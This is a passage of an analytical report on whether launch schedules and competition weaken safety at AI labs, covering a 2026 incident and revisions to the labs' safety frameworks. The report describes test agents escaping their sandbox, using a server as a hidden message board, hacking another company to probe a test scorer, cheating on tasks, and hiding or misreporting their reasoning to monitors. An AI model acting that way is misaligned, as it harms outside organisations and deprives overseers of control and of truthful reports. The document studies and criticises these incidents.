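The clearest public example of pay tied to the spread of an AI product is at Tesla. In November 2025, shareholders approved an award of up to about 424 million shares, in twelve parts, for chief executive Elon Musk. To earn each part, he must raise the company's market value to a set level, from $2 trillion for the first part to $8.5 trillion for the last, and reach one operational milestone. The milestones, listed in Tesla's 2025 proxy statement to shareholders, include 10 million active subscriptions to its self-driving software and one million robotaxis in commercial operation. The others concern vehicles delivered, robots delivered and profit.

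None of the milestones measures crashes. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the award pays for the measured task, and a robotaxi service can grow faster if the company opens new districts before testing the cars there thoroughly. But after serious accidents, the share price could fall or Tesla could lose its permits, and Musk has to stay for at least seven and a half years to collect any of the shares. These risks and the long wait give him reasons to be careful that the manager with a bonus doesn't have. We can't tell from the terms alone how the award has affected any decision about testing.

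Employees at private AI laboratories often receive a large part of their pay as equity. In October 2025, Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Such valuable equity doesn't necessarily give employees a reason to rush. In the invented case, an employee who owns 0.01% of the company would lose $20 from the delay and avoid an expected loss of $50. Like the company, she would gain from waiting, but her expected net gain of $30 is far too small to offset a bonus.

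Equity has the opposite effect if she can sell before the risk becomes known. Suppose she plans to sell $2 million of shares next month, and investors will pay 5% less if the launch is delayed until after the sale. Waiting then costs her $100,000, as much as it costs the manager. Shares also give her no stake in harm to outsiders unless the company has to pay for it.

Less is known about bonuses. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their managers' bonus terms, and listed companies such as Google's parent and Meta disclose pay in detail only for a few top executives. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the people who decide on tests earn more if a model launches on time, or whether anyone earns more for finding a reason to delay it. Public evidence isn't enough to show that bonuses caused a particular lapse at one of these companies.

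Schedules have left better evidence than pay, mostly because of an accident at OpenAI.

### How OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps on its own. The test, called ExploitGym, measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on isolating them from the internet to protect outsiders.

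In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence:

- In May, agents in training tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. They also began using the server to leave messages for each other. By 26 May some had got online, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.
- On 26 June, agents taking the cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the server.
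- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use knocked the server out. The next day, responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline.
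- By 6 July, OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network. It connected this to Hugging Face the next day and stopped the tests.

OpenAI had clear chances to stop the test on 27 June and to wait longer than 7 July before resuming tests. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Production pressure can explain ignoring a sign more directly than it can explain missing one.

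An internal team had seen the message board in May, and the responders saw it in June. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July its existence and importance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Those leaders may have restarted the tests without knowing what colleagues knew. The responders on 27 June, however, had much of the information and let the test continue. OpenAI records their advice but gives no reason for it.

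An outside investigation didn't settle the matter either. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board to look for ways to cheat on the test and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although they accepted free computing credits. Their agreement with the company excluded the quality of its safeguards and response. They could explain that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, but they had no mandate to find out why people had left the test running.

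### The employees' warnings and the reported answer

In late September 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach to warn that they feared the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the article, which DT Next republished, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

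The article also reports that, according to two employees, staff had raised concerns for months, including about weaknesses in software the company used to manage day-to-day safety, and managers dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly. Outside researchers who reported security flaws said that OpenAI at first disregarded them. One group found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Its report sat in the official reward programme until one of the researchers contacted friends at the company. OpenAI eventually paid $500, which the researcher called low for such a severe flaw.

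Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company was committed to safety, took reports seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He said the company had acted immediately on the flaws outside researchers reported. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development.

The executives' reported answer about release dates is the most direct evidence in this case that a schedule outweighed a safety request. Reporters saw messages from the employees, so the evidence for the warnings isn't memory alone. But the article paraphrases the executives' answer, and the claim that no protection followed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. The article also discloses that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

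That answer is also hard to connect to the breach because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a version of a commercial product, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%. The prototype had no launch date, so meeting one can't have been the immediate reason for hurrying it. Launch pressure could still have mattered indirectly, if executives who wanted to launch other models on time had declined to pay for monitoring every test.

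It is unclear whether better monitoring would have prevented the breach. OpenAI says that the automatic reviewer it uses in some of its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. The company had a good reason to switch off safeguards that block a model's actions, since they would have hidden what the model could do, but a monitor that only alerts staff wouldn't have interfered with the measurement. If employees asked for such a monitor and executives refused in order to save time, the refusal removed a real chance to stop the agents. But the published account doesn't specify what the employees asked for. An extra alert would also have helped only if someone had been willing to stop the test, which continued after OpenAI's existing monitoring raised an alert on 27 June.

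### Robinson's account of launch culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic. He had helped draft the company's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Indian Express. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks is needed.

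Robinson blames a way of thinking more than anyone's pay. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing an approach to safety that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards as problems emerge, a practice it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson thinks this has become too dangerous and wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He considered staying to push for change, but Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast.

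OpenAI responded that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It both paused training and held models back in the months after the breach, but Robinson's complaint is that the company waits for something to go wrong before slowing down.

His account supports the claim that frequent launches leave too little time for safety work, and his job put him in a good position to judge. But it is one person's judgement, and the published excerpts don't name a test that the company shortened to meet a date. People who resign in protest are also likely to be more critical than those who stay. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI, made a similar complaint when he left in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). Two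 such complaints from senior people, more than two years apart, are better evidence than one, although the two may have influenced each other.

If Robinson is right about the optimism, changing the bonus in the manager example would not be enough. A manager who thinks the risk is 0.01% instead of 1% expects the company to lose $5,000 by launching now and $200,000 by waiting. That manager would launch even if their pay perfectly matched the company's interests. Pay and optimism may still be connected. Robinson observes that humility doesn't come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence, and a company that promotes people for launches will select for that confidence.

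### Telling haste from plain error

Like OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked other computer systems, according to the DT Next article. Anthropic gave a technical explanation. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the company's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of which dated back to April.

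A misconfiguration is a mistake in how someone set up a system, such as leaving open a connection that should be closed. Engineers can make such mistakes even when they have plenty of time, but they will probably make more of them in a rush, and will have less time to check their work. A company can therefore truthfully report a misconfiguration without explaining why nobody caught it, even when its schedule made the mistake more likely.

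Several causes of the Hugging Face breach have no obvious connection to a deadline. The agents used previously unknown flaws in the package server. Some of the test's tasks were also probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly kept looking for another way. Training had encouraged this by sometimes rewarding agents for reaching the right result by forbidden means. The developer had rewarded the result it could measure and neglected how the agents obtained it, which is the mistake Holmström and Milgrom warn employers about.

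To tell haste from error, an investigator would want records of any safer option that someone proposed and someone else rejected. If an engineer asks for two days to check the isolation and a manager refuses because of a launch date, the schedule has affected the decision, but if nobody thought of checking, ignorance is the simpler explanation. The emails the New York Times described may be such a record, but an investigator would need the full exchange to know. For 27 June, it would help to know what the on-call staff believed about the danger and whether they expected to get into trouble for stopping the test.

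The direction of mistakes in test environments also gives some evidence of whether carelessness or pressure to save time caused them, but the comparison is biased. Carelessness should make some environments too strict and others too loose, whereas time pressure should favour whatever gets the test running. OpenAI's mistakes went both ways. In May, for example, a setting was too strict when one agent had a training task that required files from the internet but no permission to go online. Staff are likely to notice and correct such a mistake because it makes the task fail, while a setting that is too loose can go unnoticed for months. Most of the errors that survive will therefore be loose ones, even at a company that never hurries.

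Comparing the four companies does little to show whether competition caused their failures, because they are all competing with each other. Similar failures could result from that pressure, or from models having become better at escaping than anyone expected. Comparing developers with organisations that run the same tests but have no product to launch, such as government institutes, would be more useful. If those organisations misconfigured their tests as often per run, competition would seem less important. Within one company, investigators could compare tests done in the last weeks before a launch with tests of research models. The Hugging Face breach is only one case, but it centred on a research prototype, which would count against explaining the failures by launch deadlines alone.

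Outsiders have rarely had the access they would need to investigate how schedules affect safety decisions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine the training data. To judge the role of schedules, investigators would also need launch plans, staffing records and messages between safety staff and managers.

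As of October 2026, there is good evidence of schedule pressure at OpenAI, both from employees' emails and from a former insider. That pressure plausibly weakened the monitoring of tests. We don't know whether the breach would have happened at a slower company, because the unknown flaws, the impossible tasks and the failure to pass on what colleagues had seen might have been enough to cause it without schedule pressure.

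### Are AI laboratories drifting?

A single incident may be bad luck, and a claim about drift needs evidence of a pattern. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI laboratories are in the same condition as the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They extend Vaughan's account of how departures from a norm become normal, and identify four mechanisms that the cases share:

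- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until those who urge caution have to prove that going ahead is dangerous.
- Past success gives false assurance, because people take the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps information from those who need it. Nobody has to hide anything, since the division of labour and the chain of reporting are enough.
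- Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

The Boeing case is the closest of the three to a commercial AI race. When its rival Airbus announced a more efficient airliner, Boeing chose to modify the old 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines costly simulator training. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development, engineers gave the software more authority and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed and found acceptable. Two of the aircraft later crashed when the sensor data was faulty and the pilots couldn't overcome the software.

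Parts of the Hugging Face case fit this description well. The internal team's observation in May didn't reach the leaders who needed it in July, which is what Barkett and colleagues mean by structural secrecy. The advice of 27 June also put the burden of proof where they would expect, on the case for stopping. Staff who had found agents misusing a server concluded that they didn't need to stop the test, when they might have asked for evidence that it was safe to continue. Barkett and colleagues recommend reversing this default for new model releases. A developer would have to produce evidence of safety before each new stage, and the people who can halt a release would not answer to those who want to ship it.

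The argument is an analogy, though, and a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because information gets lost in most large organisations, including many that never have a serious accident. As Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, the three historical cases can't show how often drift leads to failure, since they all ended in disaster, like Rasmussen's examples. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Judging by its title, though, the review covered research that applied the concept of normalized deviance, so the studies were likely to find it.

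AI laboratories also differ from NASA and Boeing in ways that could matter. An engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but often nobody can tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal variation, which makes gradual decline harder to see. On the other hand, AI developers employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers openly, more so than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues answer that awareness doesn't help if the organisation's structure stays the same, but concede that this is hard to verify. They write that the departures of safety researchers and the changes to safety frameworks are equally consistent with drift and with organisations that are learning.

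Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting when they revise their safety rules. Researchers could collect every revision and compare its date with the dates of new safety findings and of competitive events, such as a rival's launch. If the companies are learning, revisions should follow the findings and make the rules more precise or stricter. If they are drifting, revisions should follow the competitive events and make the rules more permissive. Barkett and colleagues haven't carried out this test. It will be hard with only a few revisions per company, especially since a rival's launch and a new safety finding can easily fall in the same month.

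## Have AI developers loosened their own release rules under pressure?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened written safety rules since 2024, and they cited competitors' behaviour as a reason for the two most important changes. Both have also paused training and kept models from the public, mostly in the second half of 2026 and often after something had gone wrong. Because the companies date their revisions, anyone can try a rough version of Barkett and colleagues' proposal to compare each change with what the company knew and what its rivals were doing.

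### Less time for testing

The earliest public complaints were about safety testing. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o, released that May, into a single week. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine a new OpenAI model. Someone who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months, and said some dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months of testing. OpenAI said automated tests had reduced the time needed.

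Days later, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for testing and releasing models. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update closely followed the reports of shorter reviews. In the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI writes that it can now deploy better models more often, and so needs tests that suit a "faster cadence". Every covered model goes through automated tests. Slower "deep dives", such as work with human experts or laboratory studies, happen periodically or when an internal safety group asks for them.

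An automated test can replace months of human testing if it measures the same danger. But the problems that human testers find months into their work are often ones nobody had thought to write a test for.

### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

Under the original framework of December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version has two levels of dangerous capability instead. A model at the "High" level might help a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI may release it once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the "Critical" level might break into many well-protected systems without human help, and OpenAI must halt its development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

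The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a kind of danger if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that a careless release elsewhere would raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

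Suppose three developers have protections worth 90, 80 and 40 on a common scale. If the first two only needed stronger protections than the weakest developer, they could drop to 41, losing nearly all their extra protection. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition, and a second dangerous model may seem to add little risk when one is already easy to obtain.

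A rival's conduct can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't use this exception, because its internal safety group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement.

In the three weeks before the revision, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta released Llama 4, but OpenAI didn't accuse either company of a careless release. It mentioned only that a growing number of laboratories were building frontier models, and wrote the exception in advance.

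Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the revision also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company now handles persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. The AI commentator Zvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The old Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, and such a model could probably cause severe harm under the new definition too. OpenAI's reasoning is therefore a better justification for ignoring the lower levels of persuasion risk than the top one.

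In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the revision as a sharper focus with stronger requirements. Parts of it fit that description. For instance, OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category and started requiring written reports on whether its safeguards work.

### Anthropic's smaller revisions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central sentence, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

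By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy eight times. The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes these looser rules:

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Every six months | Frequent deadlines crowded out more thorough tests |
| October 2024 | A fixed safety margin between a tested model and a danger threshold | An informal forecast of how abilities will grow | The science can't support a precise margin |
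| October 2024 | Stricter safeguards once a model can copy itself and survive unaided | More tests, and faster preparation of safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability didn't require them |
| May 2025 | Security against theft by most insiders | Sophisticated insiders no longer covered | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse was likelier by other routes |
| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see the full risk reports | At least 200 employees do, and the rest see a lightly redacted version | Some details are too sensitive to share so widely |

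Anthropic reviewed its own compliance before the October 2024 revision, and its policy page lists four ways it had fallen short (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the specified tests with others. Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one set wasn't designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than a minimal risk. In the revision, it doubled the interval between rounds of tests and dropped the fixed safety margin.

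Anthropic's decision to double the interval between tests after running late is consistent with learning from experience, but also with the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. A grace period of a few days would have fixed the lateness, so doubling the interval needs a further justification. Anthropic's reason was that rushing makes tests worse, which is plausible, and outsiders could check it by comparing the quality of the tests before and after the change.

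The timing of the change on insiders is more suspicious. Anthropic made it on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the stricter security standard called ASL-3. Its argument for the change may be sound, but it could have made it at any time in the previous seven months. A company that found it couldn't meet the standard by its launch date might have published the same revision, and we can't tell from the log whether that happened here.

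Anthropic also tightened some rules. In 2024 it added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve the outsiders who review its risk reports.

The threshold for AI research has since proved hard to define. Under the policy as of July 2026, it isn't crossed if AI tools are speeding up research dramatically but overall progress is steady or slowing. For example, AI tools might keep progress at its usual speed when it would otherwise have fallen to half that. The tools would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed. It argues that the trend could then continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration.

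### The end of the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers protect models that could help create novel biological weapons from theft, roughly to the research institute RAND's Security Level 4, a standard meant to withstand most ordinary operations by the world's leading hacking agencies. For these models, Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones, extended to more uses. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

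*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It also stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. The change affects what happens when a future model needs safeguards that the company doesn't yet have.

Anthropic's argument for the change has four steps:

1. The risk of a catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
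2. If one of them stops to build safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models, and loses influence.
4. A promise to stop regardless of the others could therefore make the world less safe.

Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

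Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, although in Armstrong's model, companies have the most reason to cut precautions when the race is close.

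Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles the version of the two-firm game in which each firm does best by copying the other. Two hasty developers could each truthfully cite the other's haste as a reason for their own. Even if every developer adopted Anthropic's terms, one would still have to give strong evidence of restraint before the others had to match it.

Critics objected most to the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the change "massive" and argued that if Anthropic had meant its commitment to depend on equivalent commitments from others, it could have written that at the start.

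The older policy had an emergency exception. A footnote in the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Version 3.0 instead makes the conduct of rivals part of the ordinary rule.

An Anthropic board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that steering towards the Sirens would seem like a good idea once he heard them. A pledge to pause is likewise meant to bind a company before it is tempted to continue. When a model is nearly ready and a rival is close behind, the company can always find a good argument for going on, and it may even be right. Critics say outsiders can't rely on a promise that the company may replace when the time to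 keep it approaches.

To make up for the lost pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies pose anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. After readers complained that parts of the text were unclear, the company added in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.0 hadn't prevented such pauses, and the new wording doesn't commit Anthropic to them.

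### Other developers, and a score for promises kept

A year earlier, in the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind had described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and written that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In a framework published the same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it reached a critical level of risk that the company couldn't reduce. But Meta counted only dangers that its model would uniquely enable, so the rule might not apply if a rival had already released a model that enabled the same danger. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for a final version, and published one in August.

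*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide to grade 16 companies on eight commitments that companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On the commitment to protect models against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

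Those zeros reflect a lack of disclosure more than poor security, since a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would also score zero. Companies also earn points for publishing policies whether or not anyone follows them. OpenAI came first in a study that covers the period of the GPT-4o complaints, which suggests that a company can score well for disclosure and still rush its testing. The study also does not show whether competition caused the low scores, because it does not compare the same company under different levels of pressure.

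### When companies held back

In April 2026, six weeks after dropping its pledge, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It offered the model only to selected organisations, for use in defending software. The table of thresholds in version 3.0 doesn't include hacking ability, so none of those thresholds required the decision. Anthropic also made the decision before it disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The company gave up the revenue from a general release, though it hasn't published an estimate, and the restriction may have offset some of that loss by bringing attention and goodwill.

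The Hugging Face breach prompted OpenAI's first big pause. The company stopped much of its model development for two weeks and restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. If that overhead applies to all the work on a fixed set of machines, the company gets about a sixth less done.

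OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the hacking ability of Astra, a model that had no part in the breach, as a further reason for the company's new safeguards. Astra was a test of the 2025 framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. The company required stronger safeguards, which an OpenAI vice president said would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

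OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the announcement of 1 September still linked to the 2025 version. It's hard to tell whether OpenAI obeyed its rule to halt development, because the rule applied only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and the company decides when it has done so.

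On 20 September, in another escape, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to gain limited access to the internet. This led to a second halt, in which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can cut off research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model reached the public. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites Saachi Jain, the head of OpenAI's safety systems, for the reasons: the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed what a task allowed. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

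OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI instead released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, a delay of about two to seven weeks. The launch came days before Anthropic's shares began trading, but there is no evidence that this affected the date. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which suggests that investors didn't expect the pauses to ruin the company.

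The successor's safety results were mixed. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews OpenAI's published assessment, in which the model performed much like the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Those comparisons are with GPT-6, so they don't show how far OpenAI had corrected the faults that stopped GPT-6.1.

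OpenAI has made some of its new precautions permanent. It writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage, and that these requirements slow its releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn that proposal into rules.

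Anthropic reported pauses too. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to do more security work. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that, after the disclosure of its models' break-ins, Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Anthropic hasn't published what either measure cost.

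### Models that employees think nobody can safely release

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that are difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. Some think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to keep future models for internal use only or to stop training new ones.

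Researchers and employees also told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face breach supports this point, since an unreleased model caused most of the damage.

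The number of sources makes this stronger evidence of worry inside the companies than Robinson's resignation alone. It's weaker evidence about what executives will do, because the sources are anonymous, the article doesn't say how many employees share their view, and a fear that executives will put profits first doesn't show that they have.

A developer that keeps a model internal gives up sales, but its own researchers can still use the model to build the next one. A company could therefore withhold its best models from the public for good reasons and still develop new ones faster.

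Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a general halt to releases, Exame notes. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT the day before the article appeared. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price in early trading on the day the article appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, which doesn't claim that the article caused the fall. If this kind of news does lower share prices, a listed company has a reason to discourage staff from discussing the problem, as well as a reason to fix it.

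### Rivals, unworkable rules or new knowledge?

A company may loosen a rule because it has learned that a danger is smaller than it thought. This is a better explanation for Anthropic's change to its rule on models that copy themselves than for the end of its pledge to pause. Two weeks before dropping the pledge, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The rewrite that removed the pledge was long enough that it must have begun earlier, so this finding may not have prompted it. Even so, what the company was learning about risk supported stricter rules.

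The old policy may also have been unworkable. Anthropic says that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid, which is a fair reason to ask for a well-argued case instead. But that rigidity doesn't explain why the company stopped promising to wait until it had such a case. Version 3.0 still promises to wait if Anthropic is clearly ahead, so the company evidently thinks a developer with enough time could meet the standard. By its own account, it isn't confident that its rivals would give it that time.

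That leaves competition as the best explanation for the end of the pledge, and OpenAI's exception for careless rivals rests on the same concern. A company may fear that a careless rival will build something dangerous first, or it may fear losing customers and investors. Only the first fear is about safety, but either would lead to the same written policy. Drafts and board papers might show which mattered more, for instance whether anyone estimated the revenue a pause would cost.

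If researchers applied Barkett and colleagues' test using dates alone, they would look for a rival's launch shortly before each revision. They would miss this kind of pressure, because OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their rules in anticipation of what competitors might do. OpenAI named no launch, and Anthropic said the situation it feared hadn't arisen. Researchers would also have to compare the companies' stated reasons.

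## How do growth and engagement targets change what chatbots are allowed to do?

Safety frameworks like OpenAI's and Anthropic's deal with dangers such as biological weapons, but they barely cover everyday behaviour, like whether a chatbot may flatter people, flirt with them or undress them in pictures. Companies can change the limits on this behaviour in a routine update, and they often judge updates by engagement metrics such as daily users, session length and the share of users who come back the next day.

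### How a live test picks a chatbot

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the current version of a product and others a new one, then compares how the two groups behave. If the company judges a team by engagement, such tests can loosen a chatbot's limits without anyone deciding to loosen them:

1. Managers set the team a target, such as 5% more daily users.
2. Engineers build several versions that differ in tone, memory and readiness to refuse.
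3. Some users try each version for a short time, and the company records their ratings and return visits.
4. The team releases the version with the best numbers, which becomes the starting point for the next round.
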